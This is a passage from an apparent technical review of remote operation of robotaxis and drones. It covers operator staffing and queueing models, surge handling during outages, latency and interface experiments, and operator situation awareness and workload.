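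The correction needs care because waiting time depends on the number of machines. Inserting the wait of 2 minutes and 20 seconds lowers the fan-out from 41 to about 8. But with eight taxis the wait is only 6 seconds, and inserting that gives a fan-out of 34. The number of taxis assumed in calculating the wait matches the resulting fan-out at about 22, with an average wait of 28 seconds.

The correction also counts some of the operator's time twice. If one taxi waits 30 seconds while the operator helps another, the formula counts those 30 seconds as both interaction and waiting. An operator could serve more than 22 taxis if the company accepted longer waits, so the queueing part of the correction is better understood as a penalty for slow service. The part for unnoticed problems is easier to justify, because an operator who sits idle while a machine needs help loses that time. Cummings and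 Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit and don't claim that it predicts how many vehicles a person could control.

In a test of the idea, 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule in a table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and recommended changes. The fourth armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which is the objection step on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

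Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting: 63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds for queueing. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36 per cent even with the software version that acted by itself, and by up to 67 per cent with other versions.

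The recommendations in the third version backfired, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other settings. Still, the experiment is good evidence that fan-out depends on the interface as well as the machine.

Having vehicles request assistance should remove much of the time when a problem goes unnoticed, except when a vehicle never sends a request. But it may lengthen interaction time, because remote assistants, unlike the drone operators, do not keep returning to the same four machines.

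Even without queues, a company could not assign each operator as many vehicles as the fan-out allows. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance declined significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. For our taxis, a 70 per cent limit would reduce the fan-out from 41 to about 29. Above that limit, the operator's error rate *q* would probably rise along with the delay.

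### Sharing operators across a fleet

Robotaxi companies can shorten waits by letting any free operator take the next request. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies a staffing formula from call centres, known as Erlang C, to remote operators. Let *N* be the number of operators on duty and *A* the load, meaning the average number of requests that arrive in the time it takes to handle one. A load of 8 is enough work to keep eight operators busy all the time. The chance that a request has to wait is

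*P* = *X*/(*X* + *Y*)

where

*X* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

*Y* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!

If a request takes *S* seconds on average, the mean wait, including requests answered immediately, is *P* × *S*/(*N* − *A*). With 10 operators, a load of 8 and 30 seconds a request, *P* is 0.41 and the mean wait is 0.41 × 30/2, or about 6 seconds. With 70 operators who are equally busy, *P* falls to 0.047 and the mean wait to 0.1 seconds.

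| Operators on duty | Load | Time operators are busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 41% | 6.1 s |
| 70 | 56 | 80% | 4.7% | 0.1 s |
| 59 | 56 | 95% | 60% | 6.0 s |

The large pool does better because a request waits only when every operator is busy. Random peaks in requests from some vehicles coincide with lulls from others, and they offset each other more fully in a large fleet.

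As the last row of the table shows, a company could use this advantage to save money by removing 11 of the 70 operators, and the average wait would still match the small centre's. But the remaining 59 would be busy 95 per cent of the time, far above the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer, with almost no capacity left for a busier hour.

Erlang C assumes that every operator can handle every request and that no request leaves the queue unanswered. Real fleets can depart from both assumptions. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published, Waymo says it matches a request only with an agent certified for that type of task. Its staff therefore form several overlapping pools, each smaller than the total, which lengthens waits. Waymo also says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, which shortens the queue for the rest.

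### A ceiling on answered requests

The letter does not disclose how often Waymo's vehicles ask for help, but the number of agents on duty limits how often people can answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and more than 4 million miles of driving a week. A week has 604,800 seconds, so 70 agents supply about 42.3 million seconds of work. If every answer took 30 seconds and agents never paused, they could answer 1.41 million requests a week, or about one per 2.8 miles.

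Agents who were busy 80 per cent of the time could answer at most one request per 3.5 miles, and many may be much less busy than that. This ceiling also assumes that each answer takes 30 seconds. Waymo said in its letter only that an interaction typically lasts seconds, and at 10 seconds each the ceiling would rise to about one answer per mile. Vehicles could send requests more often than this, because most requests never need an answer.

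Published models assume far fewer requests. Goodall used one request per 397 hours of operation, based on how often Waymo's test vehicles left automated mode (disengaged) in California in 2018. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, used reports from the same year, which gave Waymo one disengagement per 11,154 miles. At that rate, 4 million miles a week would produce about 360 requests, or five for each of the 70 positions. A company seems unlikely to keep that many people on duty for so little work.

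Disengagements are probably a poor substitute for data on requests for remote help. Waymo's vehicles also send requests for cleanliness and occupancy checks, and sometimes for more context when they could confidently proceed without it. Models based on disengagements therefore probably understate how many operators a fleet needs on an ordinary day.

### When one cause affects many vehicles

Erlang C also assumes that requests are independent, meaning that one taxi's request does not make another's more likely. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update breaks this assumption because many vehicles hit the same problem at once. For example, the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 led many Waymo vehicles to request confirmation at dark traffic lights. Sharing operators across the fleet helps little in such cases, because requests do not fall elsewhere to offset the peak.

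Daw and colleagues studied a related problem, in which requests arrive in batches. In the system they had in mind, a vehicle that predicts trouble simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different operator, so one vehicle creates many tasks at once. They suggest that rapid bursts of separate requests may have much the same effect.

Their formulas show how much batches increase the variation in demand for operators. Suppose there were always enough operators to start on every request immediately. With a load of 56 and independent requests, the number of busy operators would vary around 56 with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the same requests arrived in batches of 14, the average would still be 56, but the standard deviation would be 20.5. A pool of 70 has 14 more operators than the average number busy, a margin of nearly two standard deviations in the first case but only about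 two thirds of one in the second.

As independent requests become more frequent, the number of spare operators needed grows roughly with the square root of the load, so a fleet that quadruples its load needs only about twice as many spare operators. Daw and colleagues found a similar saving when batches of requests became more frequent. Los Angeles has 2.1 times the peak-hour mileage of Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many operators to support all of it. Doubling the size of the batches, however, exactly doubled the staff required. A company that treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will therefore hire too few people.

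*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025), the final version of the work, adds that requests can face long waits even when staff are idle much of the time. Low average utilisation is therefore weak evidence that a control room could cope with a surge.

A longer surge can also bring in requests faster than operators can answer them. Seventy operators who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute. At 80 per cent load, they receive 112 a minute. If a power cut increases this by half, to 168, the queue grows by 28 requests a minute. After half an hour, 840 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes 6 minutes to reach an operator. Even if requests then return to normal immediately, clearing the queue takes another half hour.

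The leaner pool of 59 operators had almost the same average wait as the small centre, but it does much worse in this surge. It can answer only 118 requests a minute, so after half an hour 1,500 vehicles are waiting, and a new request waits almost 13 minutes for an operator. Once the surge ends, the pool can answer only six more requests a minute than arrive, so the queue takes more than four hours to clear.

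In this model, the queue grows without limit while arrivals exceed capacity. A real queue cannot be larger than the fleet, and some vehicles will resolve their own requests. But a stationary taxi may block the one behind it, which then also sends a request. Operators may also need more than 30 seconds to judge unusual scenes, which would lower capacity just as requests increase.

Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated and requests for help were independent. In his extreme example, an emergency lockdown disables automated driving in Boston, where about 147,000 vehicles are on the road at any moment. If each vehicle needed a remote driver, the national workforce would be far too small, even with every shift working at once.

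### What a company can do about a surge

Triage changes the order of the queue without making it shorter. In the surge above, with all 70 operators busy, one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds. If a tenth of the requests are urgent and go to the front, they wait about half a second on average, while the others wait longer than before. This is a large benefit with very little downside, provided the system can recognise which requests are urgent. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic.

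However, a priority score for each vehicle may not be enough. After the San Francisco blackout, a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam may require freeing particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Triage also has to cover calls from outside the fleet. According to SFCTA, the San Francisco transport authority, Waymo told a hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

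Answering 168 requests a minute takes 84 operators working without pauses, or 105 if they are to be busy only 80 per cent of the time. Paying 35 extra people around the clock for a rare half-hour surge would be expensive, and people on call may arrive after the peak has passed. The number of operators needed is also hard to forecast. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* studies staffing when the average arrival rate is uncertain. The basic Erlang C calculation assumes this rate is known.

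Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, writes in another of the letters to Senator Markey that it can activate more staff or transfer sessions to another centre when its operators become busy. Transfers help if the other centre has free operators, but not if all centres already share one queue. Without extra staff, the 70 operators could answer all 168 requests if they cut their handling time from 30 to 25 seconds, but hurried answers are more likely to be wrong.

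Sending fewer confirmation requests would reduce the surge. In the example, the queue stops growing if vehicles send one sixth fewer requests. The threshold for asking rises as the queue grows, but a fixed rule to confirm certain scenes does not change with the queue. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had set up its confirmation protocols during early deployment and was refining them to match the size of its fleet.

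Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator that it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives vehicles more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. This is probably the most efficient way to reduce requests whose cause the company has foreseen, particularly if many of the confirmations were unnecessary. But all the vehicles use the same software, so if it handles a type of junction wrongly, the whole fleet can repeat the error once the confirmation is removed. The company would then need other evidence that vehicles handle dark signals safely by themselves.

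Withdrawing vehicles from service reduces requests to operators even when nobody knows what caused the surge, because a parked taxi sends no requests about traffic lights. During the blackout, Waymo paused its service, directed vehicles to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Sending them all back at once could have created another surge on the same streets. Withdrawal leaves passengers without a service, and it doesn't immediately help a taxi already stuck at a junction waiting for an answer.

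Withdrawing vehicles from service works best early, before much of the fleet is waiting for help. Zoox reduces the number of robotaxis available when its operators become too busy. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. In the example with 70 operators, withdrawing enough vehicles after five minutes to bring requests back to normal would leave 140 vehicles waiting instead of 840. Operators could clear those 140 requests in another five minutes.

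## Experiments on delay, camera views and control methods

A vehicle in a queue waits seconds or minutes for an operator. Once the operator connects, the latency of the connection causes a much shorter delay. A remote driver has to cope with this delay constantly, while a remote assistant may hardly notice it.

### The 300 millisecond figure

Engineers often quote 300 milliseconds as the delay at which remote driving becomes dangerous. The number comes largely from a simulator experiment that Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues published in 2019. Neumeier (2023) reprints it in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*.

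Twenty-eight licensed drivers, with an average age of 27 and no experience of remote driving, sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three monitors. They steered through a slalom of pylons, followed a curvy road, and parked between other cars. They did each task with 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds of delay added in each direction, or 0, 300 and 600 milliseconds per round trip. The simulator itself contributed another 67 milliseconds. The table gives the median results.

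| Measure | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom: average speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Slalom: sideways variation | 1.07 m | 1.27 m | 1.41 m |
| Slalom: time outside the lane | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Curvy road: average speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Curvy road: sideways variation | 0.96 m | 1.07 m | 1.30 m |
| Parking: average speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
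| Workload, sum of six ratings | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

The 300 millisecond delay had few reliable effects on driving after correction for the number of comparisons. In the slalom, people drove about 11 per cent slower and turned the wheel further. On the curvy road they braked harder, but neither their speed nor their lane keeping changed reliably. The 600 millisecond delay clearly impaired driving. In the slalom, people drove a quarter slower and still left the lane more often. Parking showed no reliable difference at any delay, but workload rose with each increase in delay.

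These results support the conclusion that a delay of 300 milliseconds makes driving more demanding, and that how much delay a driver can handle depends on the task. They do not establish that 300 milliseconds is dangerous. The researchers tested no constant delay between 300 and 600 milliseconds, so they could not locate a threshold, and the simulated roads had no other traffic. They recommended staying below 300 milliseconds and thought trained operators might cope with slightly less than that. Three months before their paper appeared, Neumeier (2019), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, had listed 300 milliseconds as "tolerable" based on a user study.

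Some of the confusion is between one-way and round-trip delay. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the 2019 experiment as a comparison of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds, in which 150 did no significant harm and 300 clearly worsened driving. Those delays applied in each direction, and the total delay in the 300-millisecond condition was about 667 milliseconds. A 300-millisecond limit on the full round trip would therefore be about twice as strict as this result suggests.

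### Longer and varying delays

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran an experiment with 25 people, mostly young men from a university. The simulated route included roadworks, pedestrians getting off a bus, a broken traffic signal and a faulty level crossing. Even without added delay, 413 milliseconds passed between a turn of the wheel and its visible effect, longer than the middle delay in the 2019 experiment. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds, for totals of roughly 500 and 700, and compressed the video to 2,000 or 500 kilobits a second, compared with 9,000 in the best condition.

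At the longer delay, drivers changed the direction of the steering wheel more often, a sign that they were correcting their own corrections. Their average speed, a little over 20 km/h, did not change reliably. With the longer delay and the better of the two compressed videos, it stayed within 2 km/h of the best case, but the researchers could not show this for the worse video. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent at the longer delay, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so the difference may be due to chance.

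Trautmannsheimer and colleagues emphasize heart measurements most, because they consider them an early warning of overload. These results are hard to trust because the published estimates show heart rate and the interval between beats rising together, although the interval must shorten as heart rate rises. The estimates also show a higher heart rate with the better video, while the text reports the opposite.

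Both delays in this experiment were constant, whereas those of a mobile network vary. Several earlier studies that Neumeier cites found constant delay easier to handle, which makes sense because a driver can learn to steer a fixed moment ahead. The 2019 experiment tested this on a longer road where the round-trip delay changed between stretches, from 0 to 500 milliseconds. Drivers wandered more there than on the curvy road without delay, but not reliably more than with a constant delay. They also drove much faster, at about 53 km/h, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether varying delay is harder to handle.

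The questionnaires gave a clearer result, with drivers finding the varying delay more frustrating and mentally demanding than a constant 300 milliseconds. But nine of the 28 drivers complained of unpredictable delays after driving with a constant 600 milliseconds, so their impressions of delay weren't always accurate.

A designer can remove much of the variation in delay by holding back images that arrive early, so that every image is equally old when the driver sees it. This increases the average delay, and neither experiment shows how much extra delay is worth accepting to reduce the variation.

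### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

Multiplying speed by delay gives the distance a vehicle covers before a command based on a given image can take effect.

| Speed | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 1.3 m | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |
| 60 mph (97 km/h) | 2.7 m | 8.0 m | 13.4 m |

Suppose a driver on board brakes from 30 mph at 7 metres per second squared and stops just short of a pedestrian. A remote driver who reacts equally fast, but with 300 milliseconds of delay, starts braking 4 metres later and hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph.

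Driving a little slower makes up for the stopping distance added by the delay. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a remote driver at 27 mph can stop in the same distance as an onboard driver at 30 mph, if both need one second to react. By this calculation, a delay of that length is manageable as far as stopping distance is concerned. Neumeier proposes software that recommends a lower speed as the delay grows.

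Delay makes steering more difficult because each correction depends on seeing the effect of the last one. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right. For a third of a second nothing seems to happen, so the driver turns further. By the time the first correction shows on the screen, the driver has already made the second, and the car swings too far to the right. A slalom requires constant corrections, which is probably why delay did the most harm there. At parking speed, the car barely moves before the screen shows the effect of a correction.

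### When the person only advises

In remote assistance, steering and braking do not depend on the network. *Introducing ROADS* argues that this reduces or removes many of the dangers of latency. The taxi behind the delivery van, for instance, does not move while it waits. If the operator correctly answers that the van is parked, that will probably still be true half a second later.

An answer can still go out of date, mostly because of the time the operator takes to decide rather than latency. Suppose the operator sees that the oncoming lane is clear and approves a path across the solid line. A car approaching at 30 mph travels 4 metres during 300 milliseconds of latency, but 134 metres during the ten seconds an operator might spend reading the scene and deciding. The ADS can detect the approaching car when it checks before pulling out, but only if its sensors see far enough past the van.

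Stale advice is more dangerous when the operator has told the ADS to disregard something. An operator may correctly identify an object on the road as an empty bag. If the wind then blows the bag away and a child's bicycle falls in the same place, an approval tied to the location would let the vehicle drive over the bicycle. Tying the approval to the bag instead would make it lapse once the bag had gone, provided the software can tell the bag from the bicycle. Giving each answer an expiry time would also help. This could be a minute or more for a parked van but only a second or two for a gap in traffic.

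### Steering, drawing and choosing

*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) tested three ways to control a miniature vehicle remotely, using a steering wheel, a mouse and keyboard, or a touchscreen, and compared collisions, completion time, usability and workload. Participants set direction and speed at the same time with the wheel, but entered the path and the speed separately with the other two. They preferred entering them separately, although it took longer. The extra time may not matter for a single difficult manoeuvre, but it means longer queues in a control room.

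A seat that reproduces the vehicle's motion may not help remote drivers much either. The German aerospace centre DLR and Delft University of Technology tested one, and according to DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), it gave no measurable advantage in performance or driving experience at low speeds. The result does not cover faster driving, where the forces a driver feels are stronger.

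*Introducing ROADS* is the most useful comparison for remote assistance. Its 23 participants guided simulated vehicles through roadworks by dragging the mouse to draw a path, placing waypoints, or choosing one of several paths the system offered. One to four vehicles needed help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Each participant handled 30 requests in total.

Participants preferred choosing an offered path and rated it the most usable method, though it also led to lower satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw paths, partly because drawing took more inputs. Without zooming out, guiding one vehicle through the roadworks took at least ten drawn sections, seven sets of waypoints, or three choices of path. Performance declined as more vehicles needed help at once, and pilot tests had already shown that handling four was highly demanding.

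The experiment rewarded speed, which favours choosing from a list. Control room managers also need to know how often operators accept a bad proposal, and measuring this would require mixing deliberately wrong paths with good ones. The experiment also left out latency, so it did not test the researchers' assumption that delay matters little for assistance.

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir replaced steering with commands such as "Bypass from Left". They showed a clickable prototype to 14 experts, 12 of whom had extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles. In video calls of about 90 minutes, the experts worked through three scenes: a police roadblock, a junction with heavy traffic, and an obstacle in the road. All but one considered commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. Four of them added that it depends on the situation, and one estimated that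 commands would suffice in seven cases out of ten, with manual driving needed in the rest.

These results are informed opinions about 175 still screens. No vehicle moved, so Tener and Lanir could not measure driving time or collisions. Their study is more useful for the problems it uncovered. Four experts were reluctant to make a U-turn at the busy junction because it would take the vehicle off its route without solving the problem. One participant thought the sign that control had changed hands meant the passenger was now in charge. In a real handover, that mistake could leave nobody supervising the vehicle.

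### Camera and bird's-eye views

*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) tested different views on a full-size electric vehicle. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove it around a car park with a handheld radio controller while looking at a screen. The course was about 40 metres long and included a parking space, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line.

Each person drove one lap with three camera images, one with a view from above based on lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and one with the lidar view beside a front camera image. The table shows the averages.

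| Measure | Cameras | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43 | 48 | 35 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 65 | 51 | 78 |

Drivers rated the combined view the most usable of the three. It was also reliably faster and less demanding than lidar alone, but its advantage over ordinary cameras in lap time and workload could be due to chance. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", but the collision counts don't support this. Drivers hit slightly more obstacles with it than with cameras, and none of the differences in collisions was significant.

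The result weakens an earlier objection to bird's-eye views. In an online study with 150 people, Boker and Lanir found that such a view sometimes made important features harder to notice. But their participants only watched, while Kuczma's drove and had to judge their distance to cones, which is easier from above. A bird's-eye view could therefore help with parking and still be a poor choice for spotting pedestrians.

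More bandwidth does not always make a camera view good enough for remote driving. Neumeier asked people online to rate video clips of ten real driving scenes at five levels of quality, and kept the answers of 70 who had suitable screens. They judged at least one level good enough to drive with in eight of the scenes, but rejected even the best video, at about 6,000 kilobits a second, for a rainy night and a rainy twilight. Ratings of short clips do not measure how well people would drive, but the result suggests that an operator might have to refuse remote driving in weather that the vehicle's own lidar can handle.

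### The limits of small experiments

Experiments of this size can reveal a mechanism such as overcorrection, or show that one control method is slower than another, but they can't establish how often remote driving leads to a crash. In the reference condition of Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, drivers crashed 0.28 times per drive. By a standard formula, an experiment would need about 84 independent drives per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a longer delay doubles this rate, and theirs had 25. If trained operators crashed once in 10,000 drives, detecting a doubling would take about 235,000 drives per condition.

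The participants also differed from working operators, and may have driven better or worse than operators would. They had little or no training, so professionals may handle delay better. But the participants drove for an hour or two at most, knew that difficult scenes were coming, and had nothing else to attend to. In the simulators they could not hurt anyone, which may have made them bolder.

The connections were also better than those in real use. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran the whole video link on one computer, and Kuczma and colleagues used a short-range radio link across a car park. Neither experiment included a vehicle moving between mobile phone masts or a dropped connection.

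### Remote driving only where the vehicle can stop by itself

Operators of remotely driven vehicles currently choose where to drive mainly by network quality. In May 2026, Brettin and colleagues proposed choosing by the vehicle's ability to stop safely without a network connection, because no developer can guarantee the connection. A manufacturer can install a second brake circuit or a second computer, but cannot control the mobile masts or how many other people are using them. Adding a second mobile network makes connection failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

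The criterion bases the safety argument on the vehicle's behaviour, which engineers can test, rather than on the network. Before a remote driver takes a car through roadworks, the company must be able to show that the car could stop acceptably on its own if the link failed anywhere along the stretch. If it can't, the car has to wait at the entrance or take another route, however good the reception is.

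The dedicated onboard system that makes the stop has an easier task than driving through the roadworks, because it only has to find somewhere to stop within the next few seconds. It must still perceive its surroundings, and Brettin and colleagues do not accept a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle makes it without analysing what is around it. The system also needs to notice quickly that the link has failed. At 30 mph, the car travels 6.7 metres if the system waits 500 milliseconds for a missing command before it begins to react.

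Whether the proposal is practical depends on how much easier stopping is than driving. If a system needs nearly the same abilities to stop safely among cones and workers as to drive past them, the criterion would rule out many of the places where companies most want remote drivers. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example but have not tested it on the road. There is also disagreement about what should perform the manoeuvre, since ISO 23793-1 assigns it to the ADS and not to a separate system.

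Still, the criterion seems right for remote driving, though it does not replace a limit on delay. Brettin and colleagues deliberately exclude links that have slowed but still work, and the 2019 slalom suggests that a driver steering between cones with a 600-millisecond delay would already be leaving the lane.

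## Experiments on attention, workload and judgement

Even with a good connection, the operator still has to understand the scene on the screen. Researchers call this situation awareness and usually divide it into the three levels of Mica Endsley's model: perception, comprehension and projection. The operator helping the taxi behind the delivery van has to perceive a cyclist in the oncoming lane, comprehend that the van is parked, and anticipate that its driver may soon step back into the road. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who overlooks the cyclist cannot anticipate where the cyclist will go.

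### How long it takes to understand a scene

Endsley described situation awareness as something people build up during a task, with feedback from their immediate surroundings. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, keep Endsley's three levels but argue that neither condition holds for a remote operator, who "drops in" with no memory of the trip so far and sits in a room away from the road. Over video, the operator also has a weaker sense of the scene's depth and sound. However, the vehicle's sensors and reports from the rest of the fleet may show the operator things that a driver on board would miss.

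This revision is an argument, not an experiment, but Mutzenich and colleagues also collect measurements from earlier studies.

| What people had to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the positions of cars on a three-lane road after watching a video | 7 to 20 s |
| Judge how fast those cars were moving relative to their own | 20 s or more |
| Become aware of a developing hazard | about 8 s |
| Feel safe enough to take over driving in a simulator | about 12 s |
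| Take back control of a partly automated car after playing on a tablet | 5 to 8 s |
| Understand, from a distance, the situation of a vehicle that reported a failed plan | about 29 s |
| Do the same when the vehicle could not name the problem | about 162 s |

Only the last two rows concern remote operators, who were helping semi-autonomous vehicles in various kinds of terrain. The other figures come from research on ordinary driving and on drivers who were in the car, so they probably understate the time a remote operator needs. The difference between 29 and 162 seconds suggests that a request should include its cause whenever possible. But a vehicle that can't identify its problem is probably in a harder situation, so the missing explanation may account for only part of the delay.

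Direct evidence on road vehicles comes from the aerospace centre DLR. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-screen workplace on 34 people with the technical qualifications German law requires for the job. Participants handled three requests from a simulated shuttle. In one, the shuttle had stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, and the operator had to confirm that it could continue. In another, the operator set waypoints around a parked vehicle. In the third, a road was closed and the operator chose among alternative routes.

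Participants accepted a request after six to eight seconds. They then took an average of 33 seconds to clear the puddle, 51 to set the waypoints and 46 to choose a route. These times include both understanding the scene and operating the screens. An average of 43 seconds per request would lower the fan-out in the earlier taxi example from 41 to about 29.

An unfamiliar scene would probably take longer, because the experimenter had guided participants through all three situations beforehand and each participant then handled every situation three times. Practice also reduced handling time over the session in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, a German laboratory study by Nick, Käppler and Deml in which 18 people resolved requests based on six real driving videos. Scenes with pedestrians or cyclists in particular took longer the first time.

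Neither time tells us whether the operator has understood the scene correctly. Schrank and colleagues asked participants to rate their own situation awareness with a common questionnaire called SART, which calculates a score as follows:

SART score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

An operator who has overlooked a cyclist doesn't know it, and may honestly report a good understanding of the situation. The demand part of the score also overlaps with questionnaires about workload. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that workload was linked to situational demand in every condition tested, on the ground and in the air. This link may be due as much to the overlap between the two questionnaires as to what the participants experienced.

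### More vehicles and more requests

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, examines watching vehicles separately from helping them. Twenty-four people watched groups of three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles, for 15 minutes per group. They only had to notice which vehicles needed help and pass them to another operator. Their situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven. Nine vehicles caused no significant decline, at least for a short time. With only three, people tended to micromanage and often called for help that a vehicle didn't need.

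The result is evidence that a lighter load does not always improve supervision. The specific number of vehicles is less likely to apply elsewhere. Each vehicle presented a situation designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes, so a person watching five vehicles met one about every two minutes. One person might be able to supervise more vehicles if each got into difficulty less often, but could then become bored.

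In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, on the company's simulator. Each pilot supervised about 30 airborne drones for an hour and, later the same day, an average of 76. The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart activity, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. Workload did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes and generally stayed in the normal range. The researchers write that this debunks the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

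That conclusion is too strong. Six pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice. More importantly, each session contained three scripted encounters with crewed aircraft and one scripted change in the weather, so the additional drones put more symbols on the screen without a matching increase in decisions. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that fleet size matters little when the drones rarely require a decision from the pilot. In a robotaxi fleet, by contrast, doubling the number of vehicles also roughly doubles the number of requests.

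Adams and colleagues modelled the work of visually monitoring *n* drones as

*w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*)

where *a* is the workload from one drone and *r*, which they set at 0.5, determines how quickly workload grows. Going from 30 to 76 drones then adds about 17 per cent, whereas a model in which every drone adds the same amount predicts an increase of about 150 per cent. The slow growth is plausible because people can scan a display efficiently. But the full model, which also included the scripted events, predicted average scores of 78 and 92 on a scale where 60 marks overload, well above what the sensors indicated.

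Schrank and colleagues studied remote assistance, using a memory task to simulate a busy control room. Participants heard a digit every five seconds while they worked and had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. The table shows how long participants took to complete each request.

| Request | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
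|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the puddle is harmless | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Set waypoints around a parked vehicle | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Choose another route | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |

People took about 7 seconds longer with the harder memory task than with the easier one, but neither condition differed reliably from working without a memory task. This may be because participants always started with requests that had no memory task, so they had more practice by the time the extra load was added. The load had no significant effect on how quickly they accepted requests. The researchers measured speed but not accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether a busy operator makes more mistakes.

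### Measuring overload from the body

If a control room could detect an operator's overload as it develops, it could send the next request to someone else. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025) tested body measurements for this purpose, using data from 37 of the 41 participants in the same DLR experiment. Pupil size and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, changed reliably with the memory task. Heart rate, heart rate variability, blinking and eye fixation duration did not.

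Of the two useful signals, pupil size distinguished the harder memory task from the other conditions. Skin conductance was higher with either memory task than with none, but did not differ between the two tasks. Participants had to respond to the digits aloud, so speaking, or having a second task at all, may have contributed to the increase in skin conductance.

A model combining both signals identified the correct one of three load levels 58 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It distinguished load from no load correctly 77 per cent of the time, but always predicting load would have been right 67 per cent of the time, because two of the three conditions involved a memory task. The model also wrongly flagged about a third of the periods without a memory task as load. A manager could use such a signal as a reason to check on someone, but it is too unreliable to be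 the only basis for assigning the next request.

In a related DLR study, *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, heart rate and its variability did change significantly when the researchers varied how often tasks arrived, while certain features of skin conductance changed with task complexity. Remembering digits and keeping up with a queue probably strain people in different ways, so the heart measurements that looked useless in one experiment may still be helpful in a control room where requests arrive too fast.

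### Long periods with little to do

Operators of the Predator, a US military drone, spend most of a shift watching and waiting, and shifts can last up to 12 hours, according to MIT News. In a four-hour simulation at MIT, people supervised several unmanned vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time, and their ability to focus on the task declined over the four hours, but they generally became faster at responding to events generated by the system.

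This mixed result is fairly reassuring for vehicles that request help, since a bored operator may still respond quickly. It is less reassuring for vehicles that never request help, because someone has to notice their problems without a prompt.
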